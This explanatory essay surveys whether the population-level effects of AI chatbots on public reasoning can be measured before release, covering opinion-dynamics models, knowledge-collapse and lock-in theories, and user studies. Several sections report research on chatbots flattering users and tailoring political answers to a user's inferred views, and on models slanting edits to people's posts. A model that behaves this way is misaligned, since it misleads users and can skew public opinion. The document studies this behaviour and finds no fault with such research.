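# Could the aggregate effects of AI on public reasoning be measured before deployment?

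## What would be measured, and what counts as before deployment

An AI chatbot answers questions and holds conversations in ordinary language using a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce more text. People ask chatbots about medical symptoms, contract disputes, politics and problems with their partners. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At that scale, an influence too slight to notice in one conversation could still change what a population believes or how its members make up their minds.

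An aggregate effect is a change in the distribution of beliefs or habits of reasoning across a population, and it may be invisible in any one person or any one AI answer. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) points out that harmful effects of this kind can come from systems that are helpful, harmless and within policy in each separate exchange. Safety testing mostly looks at separate exchanges, checking for example whether an answer is toxic or whether the model refuses when it should, so a model could pass every such test and still make a country's opinions more alike.

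Whether anyone could detect AI's aggregate effects on public reasoning before deployment depends partly on what they would measure and partly on what "before deployment" can mean for a product that already has so many users.

### Three effects and a number for each

**Belief homogenization** is a fall in the variety of beliefs, arguments or sources across a population. When people answer with a number, such as their support for a policy from 0 to 10, the usual measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean answer. Its square root, the standard deviation (SD), is in the same units as the answers. When people answer in words or categories, entropy measures the variety. If a share pᵢ of people gives answer i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is highest when all the answers are equally common. For example, if supporters of a carbon tax give four different arguments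 for it, each equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. If 70% of them come to give one argument and 10% give each of the others, the entropy drops to about 1.36 bits, even if nobody's support for the tax has changed.

**Polarization** comes in two forms. Issue polarization is growing distance between political groups' positions on policy. Its simplest measure is the gap between group averages, for example between the average Democrat and the average Republican. Affective polarization is growing dislike or distrust between political groups. It can rise while the policy gap stays the same, so it needs its own survey questions, which typically ask people to rate how warmly they feel towards the other side.

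**Deference** means adopting an AI's answer in place of one's own judgement. A researcher asks for an answer, shows the person the AI's answer, asks again, and works out how much of the gap has closed:

deference = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 40, sees the AI answer 60 and settles on 55 has closed three quarters of the gap. When the two answers start close together, tiny movements produce huge ratios, and when they start equal, the ratio is undefined. A bigger problem is that a high score on questions the AI gets right could reflect learning, so the test must also include questions the AI gets wrong. A person who closes three quarters of the gap in both cases is not telling good advice from bad.

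### Five people, one average

Five people hold opinions at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale. The two lowest belong to one party, the two highest to another, and the person in the middle to neither. They all use an AI for a while. Here are two possible outcomes.

| | Before | After: converging | After: splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 |
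| Variance | 2 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Gap between party averages | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Average distance a person moved | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A test of average change detects no change in either case because the mean stays at 3, even though the variance falls by three quarters in one case and grows by more than half in the other. Measuring how far individuals moved does not help much either, because distance alone does not show whether they converged or split. In these cases, people moved further when they converged than when they split.

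Deference would also produce exactly the converging column if the AI gave everyone the answer 3 and everyone moved halfway towards it. To produce the splitting column, the AI would have to give each person a stronger version of the view they already leaned towards. (A model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user is called sycophancy.) A deference score is therefore not enough to predict homogenization or polarization without also knowing whether different users get the same answer.

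The variance can also change while the party gap stays the same. If the people at 1 and 5 belong to one party and those at 2 and 4 to the other, the gap between party averages is zero in all three columns, but the variance still falls to 0.5 or rises to 3.2.

Real data also show the need for several measures. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six leading chatbots, three quarters of them about a policy topic and a control group about travel. After an average of ten minutes, people in the policy group had moved by 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale on questions of US politics, and by 1.30 points on questions about how chatbots should behave. The spread of opinion hardly changed. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans rose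 by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The policy conversations may not have caused even the small rise in spread, since it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). A reader who saw only how far people moved would expect much more upheaval than the other figures show.

### Belief offloading

Changing an answer a minute after reading the AI's is a weak form of deference. The more serious worry is that people will rely on AI for their beliefs. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) defines belief offloading as using an outside resource, intentionally or not, to form, maintain, retrieve or revise a belief. It is a special case of cognitive offloading, which is any use of one's body or surroundings to reduce mental effort, such as keeping passwords in a file. Unlike a stored password, which is only information,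 a belief is a commitment that the person then reasons and acts from.

They set three conditions. In *uptake*, the person comes to believe something at least partly because of how the AI presented, combined or recommended it. In *formation*, the person reasons from the belief or acts on it. In *integration*, the belief lasts and keeps guiding thought and action in other settings after the conversation ends. Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and over time comes to look and feel like a Waitrose sort of person, although the cheaper ALDI would have fitted their actual beliefs better. If the chatbot had explained the difference in price and quality and let the newcomer choose, that would have been only cognitive offloading. The example is slight, and it isn't obvious which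 proposition the newcomer has come to believe, but it shows how a habit can grow out of a question that nobody would flag as political or risky.

The paper is not entirely consistent about whether all three conditions are necessary. The formal definition requires them all, but in a later passage uptake and formation may be enough, with integration marking the point where the belief becomes stable. This makes a large difference for measurement, because the share of the gap that closes after advice captures uptake at most. If integration is part of the definition, a study that ends when the participant closes the browser cannot observe belief offloading, however many people take part. Guingrich and colleagues list as an open question whether any measurable marker predicts which cases of uptake will last. Such a marker would let a short test before release stand in for a long one.

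Researchers use "delegation" in nearly opposite senses. Guingrich and colleagues use it for the harmless practice of having an AI do the research while keeping the decision for oneself. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use it for adopting an AI's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking or thought. They add that nobody yet knows how common this is. Most studies record willingness, intentions or self-reported use, and few observe people relying on AI when something is at stake.

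### What a test on one user at a time leaves out

Suppose a developer measured deference perfectly in thousands of separate people. Several things that matter to the population would still be missing.

AI's effect on its users may spread to other people through conversation. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a social network in which 60% of users adopt an AI tool with a slight lean on a topic. As opinions spread through the network, the average opinion shifts in the long run by up to 8.9 times the tool's average one-off bias. The shift is largest when opinion starts out almost evenly balanced, the tool favours the smaller side and people are easily swayed. This result comes from a model, but it gives a reason to doubt that a small effect per person means a small effect overall. Guingrich and colleagues suggest that a minority who offload their beliefs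 to AI could also influence friends and acquaintances who do not.

Many people also consult the same few models, which can make a group worse even as it makes each member better. If five people each get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time, because three or more of them are seldom wrong at once. If all five instead copy an AI that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority vote falls to 90% because they are all wrong whenever the AI is. Researchers call these shared mistakes correlated errors, and they call the reliance on one system that produces them algorithmic monoculture. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno take the concept of monoculture from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) and extend it to everyday advice. Creative work shows a similar pattern. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize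 Research?* (2026) reviews research in which ChatGPT made individual people's stories more creative but made the stories less diverse as a set.

Having several companies in the market may not be much protection. Hewitt and colleagues tested six chatbots from six different developers and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found no significant overall difference in how the six changed people's opinions on any of the twelve topics.

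A test that lasts an afternoon also leaves out feedback, in which what people write after using AI is read by other people and used to train later models. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) describes AI systems taking in beliefs that they helped to generate, which makes it harder to tell new information from recycled information. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that the problem starts earlier, with the people who write the training data. A developer can filter out machine-written text, but that doesn't restore the independence of the remaining writers if they had already picked up their views from a chatbot.

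The last omission has more to do with detecting convergence than with what causes it. When a newspaper slants a story, its rivals can see the slant and object. Chatbot conversations are private, so a million people could receive the same framing without any of them knowing that the others had. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this privacy makes convergence harder to notice and correct than ordinary media influence.

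### Four stages

Developers and researchers can measure at four points, and they can observe more at each one than at the one before.

Without any users, researchers can question the model thousands of times, write equations for how opinions spread, or simulate a population with software agents. They can calculate the entropy of the model's answers or check whether it gives a conservative and a socialist the same reply. They cannot observe whether people defer to the model, because no real people are involved.

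**Recruited users**, who are usually paid, make it possible to directly measure deference, as well as the variance and the party gap among participants. *DeliberationBench* belongs at this stage, though it used models that were already public. Participants typically talk to the chatbot once, alone, about a topic someone else chose.

A **limited release** gives the system to some people or places before others. People use it for their own purposes, over weeks, among friends and colleagues, which makes the test realistic. But those who have the new model also talk to those who don't, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

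After **general release** everything is in principle observable, and it is too late to call the result a forecast.

"Before deployment" here covers every stage before general release, including limited release. Including limited release is debatable because the model is already fully deployed for the people who have access, and there may be many of them. One per cent of ChatGPT's reported weekly users would be 12 million people. We include this stage because it provides the only evidence from ordinary life before general release.

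Some of what matters lies outside the new model at every stage. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list conditions that decide whether shared advice turns into monoculture, including how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' outputs are, how far each model adapts to its user, and how closely people's actions follow the advice. A laboratory can measure the similarity between outputs without any users, but it can only guess how many people will use the model and what they will have stopped using.

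### The missing population without AI

A drug trial compares people who take the drug with people who do not. For a new chatbot, few people are left to form the second group. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and by September OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion. These figures count accounts and browsers more than people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academic colleagues, which acknowledged that someone who has two accounts, or who visits from two devices without logging in, may be counted twice. Even after a generous allowance for double counting, the next model will reach a population that already uses the previous one.

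Even people who have never used a chatbot are exposed to AI's influence. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of US news articles. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research that finds vocabulary typical of language models in podcasts, and they doubt that an AI-free human baseline still exists to sample. The control group in *DeliberationBench*, for example, chatted with an AI about travel, which makes it a good comparison for the effect of discussing policy with a chatbot, but it cannot show what Americans would think if chatbots had never appeared.

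A developer can therefore only compare one version with another. This is arguably the right comparison for a release decision, since the choice is whether to replace the old model with the new one. But it can miss a slow drift. If each of ten successive versions lowered the variance of opinion by 3%, the change would look negligible in every comparison, yet about 26% of the variance would be gone by the tenth release. Surveys from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 offer a fixed starting point, but much besides AI has changed since then.

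### When a change is a harm

Even if measurements showed that a new model makes opinions more alike and people more deferential, they would not establish that the model does damage.

Opinions also converge when people learn the truth. If the five people above were estimating some quantity and the right answer was 3, the converging column shows progress. If the right answer was 5, the average squared error still falls, from 6 to 4.5, but the one person who had the right answer no longer does, so nobody is left who could persuade the others of it. For questions of value, there may be no right answer to check against. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count homogenization among their seven threats, but they grant that some standardization is good because people need consistency and a common language to understand one another. They object to convergence that systematically pushes out other ways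 of framing a problem.

Deference can also be reasonable. No one has time to master every subject, and Marchal and colleagues observe that everybody depends on the testimony and expertise of others, including scientists and journalists. A patient who drops a hunch about a rash because a reliable source contradicts it has reasoned well. Deference is a problem when it does not track reliability, so the test needs to include wrong answers. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that advice from AI may reach people who could never afford a professional, so the question is whom it helps or harms, and compared with what. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, are more alarmed. They hold that feedback loops between people and AI systems already drive homogenization and may later lead to fragmentation. They also think AI could improve collective reasoning to an unprecedented degree,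 but not by default.

How people reach agreement may matter as much as whether the agreement is correct. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that consensus without human deliberation can lack the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and helps make it binding. On that view, public reasoning could be much healthier in one population than in another with the same variance and the same opinions, and none of the three measures would show the difference.

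Hewitt and colleagues make the most concrete attempt to judge whether a change in opinion is harmful. They use the deliberative poll as a benchmark. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers again. People who disagree about tax reform may still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind about it. The researchers took 65 proposals from four earlier polls and checked whether chatbots moved opinion in the same direction as deliberation had. On the whole they did, both for US political questions (p = 0.02) and for questions about AI policy (p = 0.01), with no such pattern in the control group. However, deliberation had also narrowed the gap between the parties by 0.31 points, and the chatbots did not narrow it. The researchers warn developers against training models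 to score well on the benchmark, and note that a chatbot may produce the same shift as a citizens' discussion in a very different way.

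## Mathematical models of opinion and shared sources

Equations are the cheapest way to forecast an aggregate effect because they need no users. A modeller writes a rule for how one person's opinion changes after hearing other opinions, applies it to everyone, and repeats. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews this field, which includes physicists, economists and sociologists. It sorts the models by the rule that individuals follow and by the pattern that emerges in the population, such as consensus or polarization. The pattern is calculated from the rule, so most of the doubtful assumptions are in the rule.

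### Three rules for how people influence one another

In the DeGroot model, everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them, including their own. Person i's opinion in the next round is

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

where Tᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j, and each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose two people start at 0 and 10, and each gives 80% of the weight to their own opinion and 20% to the other's. After one round they are at 2 and 8, after two rounds at 3.2 and 6.8, and eventually both arrive at 5. Any group in which influence can travel from everyone to everyone else ends in agreement like this, barring some perfectly regular cycles. The DeGroot model therefore can't show whether AI will homogenize opinion, since it predicts complete homogenization without any AI. It can only show how an AI would change the speed of agreement and the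 opinion that people end up agreeing on.

Real populations go on disagreeing. The Friedkin–Johnsen model allows for this by giving people a lasting attachment to their first opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the person's stubbornness. If the same two people have λ = 0.3, their opinions stop changing when they are still about 5.2 points apart. According to *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (2025), researchers have validated this model in offline settings, where people deliberate with one another directly. Online, people encounter opinions at different times and on a much larger scale. Private conversations with a chatbot differ even more from those offline settings.

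In bounded confidence models, people average their opinions only with those whose opinions are close to theirs. For example, suppose four people hold opinions at 1, 2, 4 and 5. If each listens only to people no more than 1 point away, they form pairs at 1.5 and 4.5 after one round and never move again. If they listen to people up to 2 points away, all four reach 3 within four rounds.

The model can also include an AI that always answers 3 and that people treat as one more acquaintance. With the narrow bound of 1, the AI is close enough to influence the people at 2 and 4, who then influence the other two, and after six rounds everyone is at 3. But if the AI is added after the pairs have formed at 1.5 and 4.5, it is 1.5 points from everyone, which is too far to have any effect. The same AI can therefore unite a population or leave it split, depending on when it is released.

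None of these three rules can widen the range of opinion in a group, because an average never lies outside the numbers that went into it. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) describes later models that produce growing extremism by adding repulsion between people who disagree, or a tendency for opinions to amplify one another. An AI source can also produce it, because its answers can be more extreme than any opinion already in the group.

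### Adding an AI that everyone consults

Leave out the conversations between people for a moment and suppose that each round everyone moves a fraction w of the way towards the AI's answer, a:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − w) xᵢ(t) + w a

The fraction w is the deference score from the previous section, provided that the change lasts until the next round. If everybody gets the same answer, the distance between any two people is multiplied by (1 − w) each round. The variance depends on squared distances, so it is multiplied by (1 − w)². With w = 0.05, ten rounds leave 0.95²⁰ of the variance, or about 36%. This result is the same whether the AI's answer is right, wrong or halfway between the parties.

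Next, suppose that one group is at −1 and the other at +1, and that the AI gives each a stronger version of its own view, answering −2 to the first and +2 to the second. Each group starts 1 point from the answer it receives. After ten rounds with the same w, it is about 0.6 points away, so the groups are at about −1.4 and +1.4. The gap between them has grown from 2 to about 2.8, and it approaches 4 with further rounds. So whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on what the AI tells each group, and the size of the change depends on w.

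The loss of variance is very sensitive to w. After ten rounds of a common answer, 82% of the variance remains if w is 0.01, but only 12% if w is 0.10. It also isn't clear what a round is. It could be one question or a week of use, so ten rounds could take an afternoon or most of a school term.

Even a precise measurement of w would not be enough to predict how much variance opinions lose over many rounds. Suppose people are stubborn, with λ = 0.3, but still move 5% of the way towards the AI in the first round. After ten rounds they keep about 74% of their variance, and it hardly falls further. A one-session experiment could not distinguish them from the first population, which ends up with 36%.

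People also pick up new differences of opinion from work, family and the news. If these add back a little under 10% of the original variance each round, they offset the variance lost to a common pull of w = 0.05. Something like this may explain why opinions in *DeliberationBench* moved without growing more alike.

The two-group example also has a weakness, because it treats an AI that favours the user's side as an extreme opinion pulling the user outwards. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether this happens. Their 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, but it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22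 SD. A version prompted to be more sycophantic brought them together less, but still did not drive them apart compared with people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected AI advice to widen the gap.

Their explanation is that users expect some flattery, discount it and keep the information. In the equation, an AI that mostly agrees with someone at +1 may affect that person's opinion as an answer of +0.5 would. A developer who scored only the slant of the replies and put +2 into the model would get the sign of the change in opinion wrong.

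Putting the social network back in makes stubbornness matter even more. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* adds an AI to the Friedkin–Johnsen model that edits what people post. Each edit turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the opinion towards which the AI pulls and m is the share of the original that survives. When everyone is equally stubborn, influence is balanced across the network and the AI edits every post, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the AI's average one-off bias multiplied by

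(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

For m = 0.9 and the same AI, this factor is about 0.9 if λ is 0.5 and about 4.7 if λ is 0.1. For their simulations, the researchers measured the AI's bias by having language models edit real posts and recording how far the opinion moved. They assumed the values for stubbornness and for the share of people using the tool.

### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

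In the models described so far, people consult the AI automatically. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) lets them choose, and asks what happens when AI makes one kind of learning easier, such as reading a two-paragraph summary instead of the whole book.

1. Knowledge is a bell-shaped curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails.
2. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn and how. They can pay full price for a random draw from the whole curve, or take a discounted draw from an AI version that leaves out everything more than 0.75 SD from the middle.
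3. Public belief is a smooth curve fitted to the 100 most recent draws.
4. A draw pays its owner according to how much closer it brings public belief to the true curve. Everyone sees what each kind of draw has recently paid and adjusts their estimate of its value.
5. Every ten rounds a new generation takes the current public curve to be all there is to know, and the AI's cut-offs move inwards to match.

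Peterson measures the error in public belief by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two curves are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. With no discount on AI learning, the distance after nine generations is 0.09. With a 20% discount, it is 0.22, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times further from the truth (the rounded figures give 2.4). For a 50% discount, he reports a distance of 0.40 and a ratio of 3.2, but these figures are inconsistent, since 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

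The result depends heavily on the second and fifth steps. On a normal curve, a cut-off at 0.75 SD discards about 45% of all knowledge, which seems a lot for a current chatbot. When Peterson moves the cut-off to 2 SD, where a normal curve would lose only about 5%, the effect is minimal. Without new generations, the tails get thinner but there is no further damage. The progressive narrowing that gives the model its name occurs only if people, or chains of AI systems, treat the knowledge they inherit as all there is.

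An obvious objection is that as people converge on the middle, rare ideas become more valuable, so someone should seek them out. Peterson included this incentive in the fourth step, and the objection partly holds. The faster people learn what rare knowledge is worth, the smaller the collapse, and fast learning can offset a larger discount.

Other work gives the reply some support. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, the result that easy copying does not necessarily make a population better off, because copied knowledge becomes outdated. In the simulations, adding an AI to copy from does not remove the paradox, but people escape it if they override the AI and learn for themselves after a copied answer fails. *The Variance Paradox* (2025) goes further, arguing that standardized AI output can produce novelty because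 ideas in a common format travel more easily between fields.

I think the reply is weaker for public reasoning than for invention. Peterson compares the payment in his model to a patent, but a voter who finds a neglected argument about carbon taxes usually earns nothing from it. A bad political opinion also doesn't fail the way a bad recipe does, so people may never learn that they should have looked further.

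Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, start from the opposite assumption, that people get hardly any of the benefit from the general knowledge they create. Someone who studies finance to plan their own retirement also adds a little to the community's knowledge. If an AI gives them a good plan, they study less and that contribution disappears. Each person may be better off at first, but general knowledge can eventually fall to zero. In the model, this happens only if the AI is accurate enough and people's effort falls sharply enough in response, and better pooling of what humans learn always helps.

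Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the mechanism to one line. If G is the stock of general knowledge, e the average effort, δ the share of knowledge lost each period and c the contribution made by a unit of effort, then

next period's G = (1 − δ)G + c·e

The stock of knowledge settles where losses equal contributions, at G = c·e/δ, so halving people's effort eventually halves what the community knows. They point out that Acemoglu and colleagues never measured how strongly effort responds to AI, although the whole result depends on it. They also object that AI can itself add to general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. If the model includes a large enough term for AI's own contributions, knowledge no longer collapses.

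### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the feedback loop between people and the models trained on their writing will eventually leave a population confident in false beliefs, with too little variety of views left to correct them.

In the formal model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements of it and reports their overall belief to the AI. The AI combines the reports and broadcasts the result, which each person then combines with their own evidence using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. People mistakenly treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already contains their own report. They therefore count their own evidence twice, report the inflated belief, and count it again when the AI broadcasts the new result.

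Let g be the weight that the AI gives to each person's confidence, and h the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs settle on the truth with probability 1 if (N − 1)gh is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is greater. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the echoed confidence by (N − 1)gh. When this factor is above 1, the echoed confidence grows exponentially and outweighs the real evidence, which only accumulates steadily, so early errors are never corrected. With 100 people, g and h need only be slightly above 0.1 to pass this threshold.

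The lock-in condition seems easy to satisfy, especially with a billion users, if the AI treats every additional user as additional evidence. If it instead averaged its users, so that the weights g added up to 1, the number of users would cancel out and lock-in would require h > 1, meaning that people trust the AI's confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow, but they do not estimate either weight. The theorem also sets no minimum error, so a population that settles permanently on 10.01 when the truth is 10 counts as locked in.

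*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* studies a similar loop in a DeGroot population with a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves. If the AI updates slowly, some choices of training data make the final consensus more accurate at every level of segregation and reliance on AI considered, but practically none do if it tracks current beliefs closely. This standard is strict, and a fast-updating AI might still help in many particular societies. If the majority is twice the size of the minority and supplies more than 80% of the training weight, the AI always makes the consensus less accurate. Separate AI sources, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of its topic, improve accuracy on every topic.

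Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had over about a year on a site offering access to ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts from users' messages and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. They measured diversity as high when two randomly chosen concepts tended to be on distant branches. The main test covered only concepts about morality, politics or religion.

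The first prediction, that diversity would fall over time, held among people using GPT-4, but diversity rose among people using GPT-3.5. The second was that the trend would turn downwards whenever a new version replaced an old one, and on the main measure it did at all three replacements. Results on other measures were less consistent for the last GPT-3.5 replacement. When the researchers followed the heaviest 1% of users individually, all six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

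This evidence is suggestive at best. The messages record what people asked a chatbot about, and the range of topics can narrow without any change in what people believe. A new version may also be better at some tasks and so receive more requests for them. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred and suggest that AI companies run randomized trials. The test also does not estimate g or h, so even a clear result would not have shown which side of the threshold real users are on.

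### The numbers a forecast would need

The models disagree about much, but between them they require a fairly short list of measurements.

| Quantity | What it decides | Earliest stage that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI says to different users | Whether opinions converge or split | No users |
| How far one consultation moves someone | The size of the first effect | Recruited users |
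| How long the change lasts, and how stubborn people are | Whether small effects build up or level off | Recruited users, questioned repeatedly |
| How many people use the AI, and whom they influence | How far the effect spreads | Limited release, or a guess from the previous version |
| How much less people learn for themselves as AI improves | Whether general knowledge runs down | Limited release |
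| How quickly and heavily new models draw on users' beliefs | Whether the loop feeds itself | The developer's own records, in part |

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* compared the opinions that models state when asked with the slant they introduce when editing someone else's post. The correlation was only 0.41. The models expressed a positive opinion of atheism, for example, but tended to edit posts about it in the opposite direction. So a developer would have to measure an AI's influence in the tasks people use it for.

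For the fifth row, Kallel and El Louadi propose introducing an assistant to different teams, firms or regions at different times and tracking what people contribute in public, such as documentation and explanations. The study would have to distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, because Kallel and El Louadi expect the second group to matter more for a collapse. It would also have to check whether contributions had merely moved somewhere the researchers could not see. Even then, it would measure the response over months, while the models depend on the response after habits and professional norms have adjusted, which could be much larger or smaller.

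## Tests of what AI models say

Before releasing a model, a developer can learn how it answers different users by sending it thousands of questions and analysing the responses. This is practical to repeat for every new version. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen leading models almost every day and collected more than 16 million responses, according to Tech Brew (2025). It is harder to decide which features of the answers would matter to a population.

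### Counting claims

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) counted the different claims a model makes when asked about one topic in many different ways. The study tested 27 models, released between late 2022 and August 2025, on 155 topics ranging from nuclear weapons to K-pop.

1. They put each topic into 200 request templates, such as a request for an essay, and collected 1.7 million responses.
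2. A language model split the responses into about 70 million separate claims.
3. Another program grouped claims that imply each other. The statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the statement that he is not go into different groups, although a common measure of similarity in meaning gives the pair 0.94 out of 1.
4. From the share pᵢ of claims in each group, they calculated Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use for counting species:

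diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This measure converts the entropy from the first section into a number of claims. In that section's carbon tax example, diversity would fall from 4 to about 2.6, as if only 2.6 equally common arguments were left.

Diversity rose over successive versions in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen, which counts against the assumption in Peterson's model that AI's range keeps narrowing. The most diverse model, OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while the first 40 Google results averaged 3,110. GPT-5 was therefore about 16% less diverse than search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) gives this gap as 18.7%, but that is how much more diverse search was than GPT-5. Wright and colleagues consider the gap a minimum, because their sample of search results was less complete than their samples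 of model output.

GPT-5 is also far ahead of the typical model. The researchers estimate that models answering from memory average about 940 effective claims, 30% of the figure for search. When the same models look up web pages first, the average rises to about 1,600. The increase was larger for topics about the United States than for those about many other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the United States. On topics specific to one country, the answers reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language Wikipedia in five of the eight countries tested, and the local version was not significantly ahead in any of them.

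The diversity score doesn't measure whether claims are true, so a model that gives Shannon a different birthplace each time scores higher than one that always gives the right one. This may partly explain why small models scored as more diverse than large ones, though Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorize more and so repeat themselves. The search figure also counts all 40 pages equally, though hardly anyone reads that many. If most people click on one of the first few links, searchers as a group see much less than the full 3,110, and the real gap could be smaller than 16% or even reversed.

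The improvement over time also depends on the measure. When Wright and colleagues compared whole responses by their similarity in meaning, as earlier researchers had done, most of the improvement disappeared. They argue that this older measure is too coarse, since it can barely distinguish a claim from its denial. That is a good reason to prefer their own measure for counting facts. But newer models could well be giving more facts while framing each topic in much the same way, and framing may matter more to public reasoning.

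### Changing who asks

The simulated users in that study revealed nothing about themselves. To learn whether a model might push groups' views further apart, a tester has to ask the same question as different kinds of users and compare the answers. The difference between the answers measures sycophancy, and the test needs no human participants. The test is worth repeating for each version of a model, since sycophancy can rise sharply with a single update, as it did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

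In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most in a set of national surveys. When the prompt gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt began with "As a conservative Republican", the figure fell to 14–43%, depending on the model. It was 85–93% when the prompt identified the user as a progressive Democrat.

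By the main measure, which uses the full distribution of answers, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. In percentage points, it was only about three times as large. A model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of the questions also has less room to move further left.

A prompt with no stated identity is not neutral either. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, and 94% of the replies mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear, the models picked Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its answers, but a developer who tests only prompts with no stated identity may be measuring how the model responds to people it takes for researchers, pollsters or academics.

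The MIT researchers also found that models could be steered. One of them, Cen, suggested to Fortune (2025) that chatbots could start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there, instead of immediately personalizing political information.

### Moderation or pandering?

In March 2026 the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch published *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. His analysis found that the major chatbots nudge people towards moderate positions that are closer to expert opinion. According to a summary by the news site Hvylya, Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left. On average, all of them drew hardliners on both sides away from the extremes.

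In the same month, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *AI Pandering*. They found that ChatGPT and Grok adapted their agreement, news recommendations and confidence in facts to the politics they inferred from the conversation. The abstract reports that the chatbots converged towards the user's starting view in 60–90% of conversations.

Both analyses used language models to play the users, but in very different ways.

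| | Financial Times | *AI Pandering* |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | GPT, Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek | ChatGPT-4o, Grok |
| Topics | 61, from a large US election survey | Immigration, election integrity, vaccine safety |
| Simulated users | Half with a persona based on real Americans' beliefs, half with no background | Five personas from far left to far right, each in three tones of voice |
| Their task | Discuss the topic | Argue for their view and win the chatbot over |
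| Length | Several discussions of each topic | All three topics in one session, with some conversations reaching about 15 rounds |
| Main result | The user's opinion after an assumed move of 20% towards the chatbot's | Whether the simulated user declares that the chatbot has come round |

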